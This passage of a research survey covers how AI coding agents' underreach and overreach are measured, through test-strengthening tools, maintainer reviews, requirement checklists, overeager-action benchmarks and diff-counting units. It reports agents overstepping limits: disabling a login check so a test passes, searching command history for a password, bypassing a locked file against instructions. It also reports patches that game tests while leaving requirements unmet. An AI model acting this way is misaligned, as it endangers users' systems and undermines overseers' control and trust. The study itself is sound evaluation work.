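3. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair it.
4. PatchDiff discards tests that exercise other functions and runs the rest 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test that passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

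PatchDiff found a differentiating test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' tests had caught only 45 of these.

One of the patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a user reported that it also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the faulty check. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which allowed ordinary points and passed the tests but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test revealed this by trying to create one.

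### How many of the differing patches are wrong

Two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand, using the issue, the developers' patch and the test results.

| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: breaks existing behaviour | 11 |
| Wrong: fixes only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: adds an irrelevant change in behaviour | 3 |
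| Wrong: contains a clear coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Undecidable | 51 |

The six partial fixes are the clearest cases of underreach. One was for a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that made a clustering method crash if the user set one of its parameters to a fraction between 0 and 1. LearnByInteract's patch removed the original error but caused a different one for some fractions.

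The 11 patches that break existing behaviour also leave a requirement unmet, if preserving that behaviour counts as a requirement. But overreach caused some of the failures. Wang and colleagues attribute 8 of the 22 wrong patches to faulty behaviour changes that were absent from the developers' patch. In 21 of the 77 cases, the system's patch differed from the developers' because it added something, and in only four because it left something out.

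The 51 cases are undecidable because they depend on requirements that nobody wrote down. One issue, for example, described a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib when a program tried to save a figure object for later use. With the developers' fix, a reloaded figure can still access its canvas, the object it is drawn on, but with CodeStory's fix it can't. The issue doesn't mention the canvas, so there is no way to tell whether CodeStory's fix is incomplete.

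If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' full test suite without PatchDiff flagging them. That makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%, so the systems' published resolve rates were about six points too high. This estimate treats every undecidable patch as correct. If all of those were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

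The same calculation for partial fixes alone gives about 20 patches, or 2.3% of those that passed. That is a low rate of underreach, but the estimate is based on six cases. PatchDiff tests only functions that the developers' tests already call, so it could easily miss an omitted feature that has no tests. It also can't detect a requirement that the developers also left unmet.

*SWE-ABS*, a larger and more recent check by Yu, Cao and colleagues, found more failures. It strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Stricter tests aren't always fairer, however, because a test can easily require behaviour that the issue never specified, as the Matplotlib case suggests.

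### What maintainers would reject

A maintainer can notice omissions and faults that no test covers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, covering 95 issues. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it (add it to the project) or request changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell them which patches were written by AI.

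The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Because the maintainers reviewed only 47 original patches, the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

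Half of the patches being unacceptable doesn't mean that half left a requirement unmet. METR's reasons for rejection correspond only loosely to underreach and overreach:

| Reason | What it covers | Corresponding error |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | Mostly underreach |
| Breaks other code | The patch touches unrelated code and breaks it | Overreach that also breaks an unwritten requirement |
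| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | Partly overreach, partly style |

METR had no separate category for unnecessary code, so a maintainer who objected to 40 unnecessary lines and one who objected to variable names would both choose code quality. METR also recorded only the main reason, so a patch that was incomplete and contained unnecessary code appears under just one category.

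The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more failures of core functionality among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches moved from failing the tests to having only quality problems. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to something they would merge. The developers' patches averaged about 90%. When METR counted every patch that passed the tests and was rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. Many of the rejected patches therefore needed more than minor fixes.

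METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that person's standards may explain much of the difference.

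### Scoring each requirement separately

A merge decision is still a single verdict on the whole patch, whereas measuring recall requires a checklist with a score for each item. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) used an early checklist of this kind for DevAI, a set of 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements and 125 optional preferences. Some requirements depend on others, so one early mistake may cause several to fail. For example, a program that loads the wrong data can't plot its results correctly.

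*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits 100 tasks into 512 requirements, three to seven per task. The tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Most of the work is building new software rather than changing an existing program, but recall works the same way. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements, including some that were only implied, from the clients' requests and their conversations with freelancers. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked the requirements against the tests.

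Each requirement has its own tests, so no judge has to decide whether the software meets it. Li and colleagues confirmed that the tests accept two different correct programs for every task, and that the starting code meets none of the 512 requirements. For each task, they also wrote a faulty program that violated one requirement, and the tests caught every fault. They did not do this last check for the other 412 requirements.

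The table shows the share of tasks that each of five models fully completed and the share of requirements it met. The last column can be calculated from the other two, since a completed task has a recall of 1.

| Model | Tasks completed | Requirements met | Requirements met on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0% | 88.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 84.4% | 64% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55.0% | 85.9% | 69% |
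| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0% | 82.7% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39.0% | 77.8% | 64% |

When these models failed a task, they still met about two thirds of its requirements. Ranking models by tasks completed can also give a different order from ranking them by the share of requirements met. GPT-5.6 Sol completed two more tasks than Qwen-3.8 Max but met a smaller share of the requirements, although both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

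In this experiment, each model could question a simulated client before starting work. GPT-5.6 Luna met only 37.5% of the requirements without that conversation, but 93.2% when it had the complete requirements in writing. Most of its apparent underreach on the bare request was therefore due to missing information. Low recall is better evidence of a fault in the agent when the requirements were in the request or in something else the agent could consult.

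### Who judges the items, and how reliably

Some requirements are hard to test automatically, such as warning the user about a risk. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses written criteria for these. Its benchmark has 60 tasks and 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. A senior software engineer writes the request and criteria for each task, another reviews them, and both check how well the criteria work on attempts by several agents. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, then reads the record of an agent's work, inspects and runs the code, and marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail.

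The criteria describe outcomes so that they don't exclude valid alternatives. In an invented example from Heiner and colleagues, a user wants the program to acknowledge incoming messages even when it fails to process them, so that the senders stop resending. A design meets the criterion if it keeps the failed messages from being lost, or if the agent warns the user that they will be.

To check how reliable such verdicts are, Heiner and colleagues had two engineers judge the same 293 items. The engineers agreed on 85% of them, and three language models each agreed with the first engineer about as often (85% or 86%). However, the items came from only five tasks, and GPT-6 Sol wasn't one of the three models. When all three models agreed, the engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement.

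*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, reports that an agent able to investigate the work had about 90% agreement with human judges on DevAI. An ordinary language model had only 60% to 70%.

At 85% agreement, two judges would differ on about three items in a list of 22. If some of these differences go in opposite directions, they partly cancel out in a recall score. They matter more when failing one item fails the whole attempt. In sudo L7, an attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion in the two highest severity classes (about six criteria per task), so one changed verdict can turn a pass into a failure. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts under this rule.

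A checklist can also mix criteria for missed requirements with criteria for unnecessary work. In one sudo L7 task, a user asked for a way to split donations between charities, which the app already had. Claude Opus 5.5 built a second system for it, with 267 passing tests. The criteria reward an agent for pointing out the existing feature, so an agent that builds a duplicate loses credit. A researcher calculating recall from such a list would have to exclude the criteria that penalise unnecessary work.

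Partly met requirements also need a scoring rule. *SWE-Recreation* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software, gives 1 for full behaviour, 0.5 for partial behaviour, 0.25 for a placeholder and 0 for something broken. If a change meets two of four requirements fully, one partly and one with a placeholder, its recall is 2.75/4, or 0.69. Without partial credit, it would be 0.5. The scale is a convention, and a placeholder may be of little use to someone who needs a working feature.

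### How splitting requirements changes recall

Recall also depends on how finely the author of the checklist divides the request. Missing one item lowers recall by 1/2 if the checklist has two items and by 1/6 if it has six. Suppose a change makes the login ignore stray spaces but never logs a failed attempt. Recall is 1/2 if each requirement is one item. It rises to 5/6 if the author splits the spaces requirement into five items, for leading and trailing spaces on the website and in the phone app, and for tabs. It falls to 1/6 if the author instead splits the logging requirement into five, for the time, the email address, the device, the reason for the failure and the number of attempts.

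| Checklist | Items met | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One item for spaces, one for logging | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Five items for spaces, one for logging | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| One item for spaces, five for logging | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

The code is the same in every row. If a change satisfies S of R requirements, splitting a satisfied requirement into k satisfied parts raises recall to (S + k − 1) / (R + k − 1), unless it was already 1. Splitting an unmet requirement into k unmet parts lowers recall to S / (R + k − 1), unless it was already 0. Splitting can also reveal partial success. If the change had logged only the time and email address, it would have met two of the five logging items, and recall in the last row would be 3/6.

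How the requirements are divided also affects comparisons between changes. Suppose a second change logs failed attempts in full but ignores the problem with spaces. It ties with the first change on the two-item list. It scores 1/6 against the first change's 5/6 when the author splits the spaces requirement, and 5/6 against 1/6 when the author splits the logging requirement instead. Splitting a requirement gives it more weight even though nobody decided that it matters more.

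This can happen in real benchmarks because their lists of criteria vary widely in length. The lists in sudo L7 range from seven criteria to 57. With equal weights, missing one criterion would lower recall by 14 points on the task with the shortest list and by less than two on the task with the longest. Pooling all the criteria would also make the task with the longest list count eight times as much as the one with the shortest. Li and colleagues avoid this uneven weighting of tasks by calculating the share of requirements met within each task before averaging across tasks.

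Other rules make it harder to tailor a list to a particular solution. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of interactive coding sessions, fixes each task's list of goals before anyone scores an agent's work. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) ties each item to a quotation from the task and lets the judge abstain when the record lacks enough evidence. But an author who follows both rules can still write one item or five from the same sentence, which can change the recall score. A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't have this problem, because a change that misses any part of the request fails however the list divides it. Anyone who reports recall should publish the checklist with the score, so readers can see whether 0.83 means one small omission or half of what the user asked for.

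## Edits and actions that work but were not authorised

A change can do something the user would never have allowed, even if every edit in it is needed to pass the tests. Qu and colleagues give an example from OverEager-Bench, their benchmark of overeager actions. A user says that the test of an admin page fails with the message "unauthorized" and asks the agent to make it pass. The function that should check each visitor's login is faulty and turns everyone away. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the function to let everyone in, left a comment where the check should go, and reported that the test now passed.

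The removal test would count this edit as needed, and comparing it with a reference patch would show only that it differs from the developers' fix, as many good fixes do. In another scenario, a user asks Claude Code to deploy a service, and Claude Code searches the user's command history for a database password, an action that would not appear in any patch.

### How OverEager-Bench detects a violation

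OverEager-Bench has 500 scenarios in 24 categories, such as deleting too much during a cleanup or weakening a security check. Each scenario is a harmless request that an agent can complete without exceeding its limits. For each action that would exceed them, Qu and colleagues write a trap, a rule that fires if the run's record shows that action. A trap may check for a deleted file, a certain command or a text pattern in a file. In the admin page scenario, one trap fires if the agent removes the login check from the page, and another fires if the agent keeps the check but makes it do nothing.

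Qu and colleagues use a small program to intercept and record the agent's shell commands. Agents also read and edit files with built-in tools that bypass the shell, so the record also includes the agent's own log of its actions and a comparison of the files before and after the run. The traps still miss actions that leave no record, and any kind of overreach that nobody anticipated.

A run counts as overeager if at least one trap fires, so the main result is a violation rate:

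violation rate = runs with at least one violation / all runs

Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests on four agent products (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) with six language models. Across the 15 combinations they tried, the violation rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7% and averaged 10.8%. They don't report what share of each agent's edits or actions was unauthorised, so these figures can't be converted into precision.

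### Removing the statement of consent

The benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can work out for itself what it may touch, but the agent does not have to do this if the prompt lists the limits. To see how much this matters, Qu and colleagues prepared 76 scenarios in two versions, which were identical except that only one included a block of text headed "Scope of consent". The table shows the violation rates for Claude Code.

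| Model running in Claude Code | With the consent block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of the 76 scenarios) was in a non-Anthropic model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar increase. All three differences are statistically significant.

The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where the wording of the request, the files and the traps also vary. With GLM-4.6, the violation rate was 14.4% in scenarios without stated limits and 11.8% in those with explicit limits. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 paired scenarios by hand and describe the effect there as an upper bound. The 21.1% rate for MiniMax-M2.7 also fell to 6.6% when they repeated the test with a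 different random seed. The paired scenarios therefore show that stating the limits can prevent violations, but not that it usually prevents most of them.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play the user from that point on. In one test, the agent needed to edit a file locked against changes. When the project's instruction file prohibited bypassing the lock, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did. Kimi K3's behaviour is clearer evidence of overreach than a violation of an unstated limit, because it had been told not to bypass the lock.

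### When the ticket doesn't settle the boundary

Sometimes the limits aren't written down because nobody has decided them. A small, self-published experiment from 2026 tested what agents do in this situation. Its author calls the skill "ticket discipline", where a ticket is a written request in a team's task tracker. The ticket asks for a new "expedite" priority in a program with two queues, one for returned goods and one for the warehouse. Both queues use the same function to interpret priorities.

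The task has three versions. In the first, the ticket and the project's policy limit the new priority to returns, so the edit belongs in the code for that queue, and changing the shared function would be overreach. In the second, they approve the priority for the whole platform, so the edit belongs in the shared function, and changing only the returns queue would be underreach. The third doesn't specify which queues should have it.

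The agents respected the boundary in every run where the ticket stated it, 12 in the first round and six in a later one. The third version had nine runs, three for each of three combinations of model and agent program. The prompt included an instruction to ask for clarification if the agent couldn't justify a choice. In five runs, the agent asked and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, twice in the returns queue and twice in the shared function.

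All four changes passed every test, including the tests the author ran on a clean copy of the project. Better tests would not have helped, because anyone writing a test of whether the warehouse queue accepts the new priority would have to assume an answer to the question the ticket left open. The four changes also have no meaningful precision score, because nobody had decided which edits were justified. An evaluator can still count them as violations of a rule that agents must ask first.

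The author adopted that rule before the runs and doesn't claim it is right for every deployment. Asking takes a person's time, and the five runs that asked left the feature unfinished. The experiment had only nine runs on one invented task, and the three combinations differed in too many ways to compare the models. It shows that a change can pass its tests without anyone having authorised it, but it can't show how often agents guess.

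*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) offers more evidence on that point, although its tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets rather than code. Eleven models each attempted 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when she had sent two with that subject. Although instructed to ask if a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs.

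### Violation rate or precision

Suppose one agent makes 40 edits, one of them unauthorised, and another makes four edits, three of them unauthorised. Precision, the share of edits that were authorised, is 0.975 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. Each run still counts as one violation in the violation rate, which measures how often a user can expect at least one unauthorised action.

The violation rate also depends on the length of the task. If each action has a probability p of being unauthorised, independently of the others, a run of n actions has a violation with probability

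1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action independently has a probability p = 0.01 of being unauthorised, the chance of at least one unauthorised action is about 10% in a run of 10 actions and 63% in a run of 100. Expected precision is 0.99 in both cases. An agent may therefore have a higher violation rate (the share of runs with at least one unauthorised action) only because its tasks are longer, so violation rates are best compared on the same tasks.

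Precision suits problems that grow with each extra edit, such as the time a reviewer spends. A violation rate is better when a single action can do damage that no amount of good work makes up for. An agent that makes 99 justified edits and deletes the only copy of a live system's passwords still has a precision of 0.99. A violation rate also works for actions that are hard to count as edits, such as reading a private file. An agent can raise its precision by padding a run with small justified edits, but this doesn't improve its violation rate.

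An agent that does nothing has a violation rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with a measure of completed work. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest violation rate over all 201 tasks, 5.5%, but also tied for the lowest share of goals reached, 85.6%. But differences in goals reached don't fully explain the differences in violation rates. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached about 88% of the goals, with violation rates of 7.5% and 23.9% respectively.

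A single rate also doesn't show which limits the agents crossed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gives a separate rate for each kind. On coding tasks, agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59.33% of cases and created unrequested drafts or test files in up to 10.33%. With few exceptions, they changed functions' signatures, which specify how other code calls them, in less than 5% of cases. Separate rates let someone who welcomes extra tests disregard the second figure.

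### Tacit permission and the evaluator's policy

The main objection to all these violation rates is that permission is often tacit. For example, many maintainers expect tests with a bug fix even when the request doesn't mention them. An action labelled "unauthorised" may therefore have broken only a policy the evaluator chose.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by the same group, shows how much the evaluator's choices can affect the results. It kept the earlier definition of an overeager action but also flagged any run in which the agent added or deleted a file without being asked. OpenHands had the lowest violation rates in OverEager-Bench and the highest in *SNARE*. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% to 42.8%, while Claude Code's fell from 27.7% to 19.6%. The new rule isn't the only possible cause, because *SNARE* also used new scenarios, added mild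 pressure to them and concentrated its runs on the scenarios that triggered the most violations. But Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule counts files the user would have accepted.

Human judgements support the same conclusion. For OverEager-Bench, two people labelled 50 runs, 25 of which had set off a trap. One person considered 15 of the 50 overeager and the other 19. They agreed on 88% of the runs, so both must have flagged the same 14. Each of the other 11 trapped runs was therefore acceptable to at least one of them, even though both could see whether a trap had gone off before they gave their judgement. Qu and colleagues report that 76% of the trapped runs were truly overeager, which matches the count of 19. If both people had to agree, the figure would be 56%.

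A strict policy can also make vague requests look more dangerous than they are. *OverAct* (2026) counts an agent as exceeding its authority if it accesses more information than the explicit request strictly requires, a criterion the paper calls deliberately conservative. Violations rose sharply as requests became less specific. The criterion may explain part of that increase, because a vague request explicitly requires very little, while the person who wrote it may expect the agent to look at more than the request mentions.

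Lim and Neo use a looser standard: whether an action goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect. This allows for tacit permission, but a language model has to judge what is reasonable. In one of their tests, the user only asks questions, such as why a piece of code is slow, and any change the agent makes counts as a violation, although some users who ask that question do want the code made faster. Lim and Neo have the judge flag close calls so that readers can separate them from clear violations. They also score how far each agent exceeded its instructions on a scale from 1 to 10. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, although the yes-or-no violation rate reached 94% for one model on one test.

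The objection is much weaker for the worst cases. Hardly any policy would allow an agent to disable a login check to make a test pass, and a user who has explicitly forbidden an action hasn't tacitly permitted it. For other cases, evaluators can publish their policy and score the same runs under a more permissive one, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does. In the 50 labelled runs from OverEager-Bench, the violation rate is 28% if both labellers must flag a run, 40% if one is enough, and 50% if the traps are used to identify violations.

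## How the counting unit changes the score

Researchers don't agree on what to count as one edit. The Precise Debugging Benchmark counts lines, Zhu and colleagues count tokens, and Goel and colleagues count blocks of lines. The same patch can have high or low precision depending on the unit.

### One patch in five units

In this invented example, someone asks for three changes to a program that downloads reports: retry failed downloads, skip empty reports and show progress. The patch makes the first two changes but not the third. It also contains three hunks nobody asked for, including one that turns off the check of the server's security certificate.

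| Hunk | File | What it does | Justified | Lines | Tokens | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Retries failed downloads | Yes | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| B | 1 | Skips empty reports | Yes | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 1 | Refactors other functions | No | 30 | 150 | 40 |
| D | 2 | Turns off the certificate check | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 | Reformats code | No | 19 | 0 | 0 |

A modified line counts as one line here. Hunk E changes only the layout, so it changes no tokens or syntax-tree nodes. Hunk C changes far fewer nodes than tokens because much of it moves existing code, and a comparison of syntax trees can count a moved piece as a single change.

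The next table gives the precision of the whole patch and of the same patch without one of its unrequested hunks. File 1 counts as justified because the request called for changes to it.

| Unit | Whole patch | Without C | Without D | Without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hunk | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Line | 10/60 = 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
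| Token | 50/201 = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Node | 30/71 = 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Turning off the certificate check is probably the most dangerous edit in the patch, but leaving that edit out raises precision in lines only from 10/60 to 10/59. Leaving out the harmless reformatting raises it more. The refactoring accounts for almost all the precision lost in tokens and nodes, but it doesn't lower precision in files, because it is in a file that the patch had to change anyway. Precision in hunks improves by the same amount whichever unrequested hunk the agent leaves out.

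Recall is 2/3 in every case. It depends on how finely someone divides the request, not on how they divide the patch.

### Files and hunks

Counting files rewards a patch for staying in the files that the request concerns. It doesn't measure how much the patch changes inside them, so an agent could rewrite all of file 1 and keep the same score. A stricter rule could require every hunk in a file to be justified, but then file 1 would fail because of hunk C, and precision would be 0. Neither score is a good description of a file with ten justified and 30 unjustified lines.

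The unit can also affect comparisons of patch size. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by coding agents with 5,081 by people. The human ones tended to be larger, as measured by Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen human pull request is larger than a randomly chosen agent one, minus the probability that it is smaller. Delta was 0.45 for files touched, a medium difference by the usual thresholds, but 0.32 for changed lines, a small one. The two groups weren't working on the same tasks, so the figures are weak evidence about overreach.

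Hunks are finer than files, and they correspond to separate places in the code that a reviewer has to look at. But a hunk of two lines counts as much as a hunk of 30, and a hunk can contain both justified and unjustified lines, just as a file can. If the agent had put the refactoring directly below hunk B, the two would have formed one hunk. If a hunk with any justified line counts as justified, precision would then have risen from 2/5 to 2/4, even though the patch contained the same unrequested code.

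An agent could also raise its score by spreading a justified edit over several places, since each place would count as another justified hunk. Goel and colleagues count a new file as one block whatever its length, which causes a similar problem. A new file containing one requested function and five unrequested ones would count as one needed edit.

### Lines and tokens

Counting lines avoids giving a two-line hunk the same weight as a 30-line one, but it makes the score depend on layout. If the agent in the invented patch had wrapped the eight lines of hunk A into 24 shorter ones, precision would have risen from 10/60 to 26/76, or 0.34, with no change in the program's behavior. Putting unrequested code on a few very long lines would also raise precision. Running the same automatic formatter on both versions before comparing them removes most of this effect, but it also hides reformatting like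 hunk E.

Line counts also exaggerate some simple edits. *srcDiff*, by Decker, Al-Ramadan and colleagues, gives an example from the office suite KOffice, where a developer put one statement inside a new `if` and replaced one name in that statement. An ordinary diff shows one line removed and three added, because the indentation and the name both changed on the original line. If someone moves a 30-line function without changing it, the diff shows 30 lines removed and 30 added.

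Counting tokens solves the layout problem because wrapping a line leaves them unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also considered CodeBLEU, which scores two programs partly on the short token sequences they share. They rejected it because a needlessly large patch can still score well if its style resembles the reference.

Token-level Levenshtein distance has no edit for moving code, so a moved function usually counts as a deletion and an insertion. Renaming a variable that appears 20 times counts as 20 edits, although a reviewer would probably see it as one decision.

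Counting by any small unit can also let an agent raise its precision by writing a longer fix. If hunks A and B took 150 tokens to do what they now do in 50, and all of those tokens counted as justified, precision would double from 50/201 to 150/301. The Precise Debugging Benchmark guards against this by giving credit only for the shortest working piece of a repair.

### How GumTree compares syntax trees

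Counting syntax-tree nodes requires a program that matches the nodes of the old tree with those of the new one. Falleri, Morandat and colleagues introduced GumTree for this purpose in *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (2014), and *BDiff* (2025) reports that many later tools build on it. GumTree describes a change as an edit script, a list of edits of four kinds: adding a node, deleting one, updating its value, and moving a node together with everything below it.

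The small Java function below follows an example by Falleri and colleagues, with different names and strings:

```
public String label(int n) {
    if (n == 0) return "none";
}
```

The new version is:

```
private String label(int n) {
    if (n == 0) return "zero";
    else if (n == -1) return "none";
}
```

GumTree compares the two versions in four steps:

1. Starting at the top of both trees, it looks for identical subtrees, largest first. Here it finds the condition `n == 0` and the statement `return "none"`, among others. It ignores single names, which would otherwise match all over the program. If a subtree has several possible partners, GumTree prefers the one whose parent node has the most similar contents.
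2. Working up from the bottom, it matches larger structures, such as two `if` statements, when enough of their contents already match.
3. Inside each pair of structures it has just matched, it looks for further matches among the leftover nodes. This is how it pairs `public` with `private`. The step uses a slow but exact algorithm, so GumTree skips it for structures with 100 nodes or more.
4. It works out the edit script from the matches. A node without a partner is an addition or a deletion. A node whose partner has a different value is an update, and one whose partner is somewhere else in the tree is a move.

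For the second step, GumTree needs a measure of how much two structures have in common. If the old structure contains a nodes, the new one contains b, and m of them already match, the measure is

similarity = 2m / (a + b)

The old `if` contains five nodes. The new outer `if` contains 12, including matches for all five, so their similarity is 10/17, or 0.59. The new inner `if` contains six, of which only the two in `return "none"` match, so its similarity to the old `if` is 4/11, or 0.36. GumTree therefore matches the old `if` with the outer one. Falleri and colleagues recommend requiring a similarity above 0.5.

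The final script has nine edits. Seven add the nodes of `return "zero"` and of the new `if` with its condition, one moves `return "none"` into that `if`, and one changes `public` to `private`. A line diff would show two lines removed and three added, but would not show that `return "none"` already existed.

GumTree relies on these rules of thumb because finding the shortest possible script is impractical once moves are allowed. Three members of the research team checked its output on 144 pairs of files with small changes. A majority found it easier to understand than a line diff in 66 cases, harder in 12 and equivalent in 61. They were rating their own tool, and the sample didn't include the large changes that cause the most trouble.

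### Where the matching goes wrong

*A Differential Testing Approach for Evaluating Abstract Syntax Tree Mapping Algorithms* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2021) reports that GumTree matched nodes inaccurately in 20% to 29% of the file revisions examined, and that two related tools had similar rates. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) traces such errors to several of GumTree's rules.

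GumTree can match each node with only one other node. If a developer replaces two copies of the same code with one shared function, GumTree can match only one of the copies with that function. In an example from the storage system Alluxio, it matched the other copy with unrelated new code. GumTree also compares only one pair of files at a time, so it can't track code that moves to another file. In a commit to the database Crate, it showed methods that had moved between files as renamed versions of other methods.

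GumTree can also match nodes that have the same type in the tree but different roles in the program, such as a variable name and a method name.

The preference for short edit scripts also causes errors. In the build tool Buck, a developer moved most of the function `getAllPaths` into a new function, `getAllPathsWork`, and had the old one call it. GumTree reported that the developer had renamed `getAllPaths`, because a rename needs fewer moves. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis's extension of RefactoringMiner correctly identified the extracted function and produced a longer script. A more accurate tool can therefore count more edits in the same patch, so the tool and its version should be reported with any precision score based on nodes.

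Alikhanifard and Tsantalis report that most tools of this kind do reasonably well on bug fixes, which are usually small, and worse on refactorings. This is a problem for measuring overreach, because unrequested refactorings are one of the main things to look for. The node count is likely to be least reliable for patches like the invented example, where most of the unjustified code is in hunk C.

Even correct matching can make a large reorganisation look small. Moving a whole function counts as one edit, however many lines it contains, so an agent could rearrange a file with little loss of precision. Counting every node inside the moved function instead would treat unchanged code as edited.

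Most syntax trees also omit some of the source code. Decker and colleagues note that existing tools discard whitespace, comments and preprocessor directives (instructions in languages such as C that the compiler carries out before reading the rest of the program). Ignoring whitespace is usually harmless, but deleting a comment that warns developers about a hazard may not be, and changing a directive can remove a section of code from the finished program. With such a tool, each of these edits would count as 0 nodes, the same as hunk E.

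Nitters (2025) notes in *Scalable Structural Code Diffs* that large trees take a long time to compare. Newer variants of GumTree replace the exact search in the third step with a faster approximation, which is another reason two versions may give the same patch different counts.

### Patches with a single block

Goel and colleagues originally planned to use GumTree to divide patches into statements and group those that depend on each other. This might have kept an unrequested helper function from looking necessary just because an equally unrequested call depends on it. They switched to blocks of lines because these work in any programming language and a program can undo them exactly. The drawback is that more patches consist of only one block.

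A patch with a single code block has a necessity precision of 1 by definition. Removing the block would restore the old code, which doesn't solve the task, so the block counts as needed. The score is the same whether the block contains only a one-line fix or also includes 30 unnecessary lines.

Patches with a single code block raise all the averages. They make up 50% of the developers' patches, 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 39% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The developers' mean on SWE-bench Verified is 0.864 over all patches but 0.729 over those with at least two code blocks. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 5's mean falls from 0.922 to about 0.79 on its multi-block patches, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's falls from 0.765 to about 0.61.

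Leaving out single-block patches makes the averages more informative, but it also discards many of the most restrained patches. A model that usually fixes bugs with one small edit is then scored only on the minority of tasks where it changed more than one block.

### Does the unit change the ranking of models?

Goel and colleagues recalculated the scores in two ways to see how much their choice of counting unit mattered. One version used only patches with at least two code blocks. The other kept all the patches but weighted each block by its number of changed lines. The ranking of the 18 models hardly changed, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with the original ranking. Necessity precision remained unrelated to the share of tasks a model resolved, and the three Gemini Flash models still scored significantly below the developers in both versions.

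The size of the gaps was less stable. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.3 Codex led the developers by 11.1 and 11.6 points in the original calculation, but by 6.9 and 7.9 points on multi-block patches. On SWE-bench Verified under the strengthened oracle, the agents' average deficit grew from 4.5 to 11.0 points when Goel and colleagues used only multi-block patches. The measured gap between agents and developers therefore depends heavily on how many single-block patches are in the sample.

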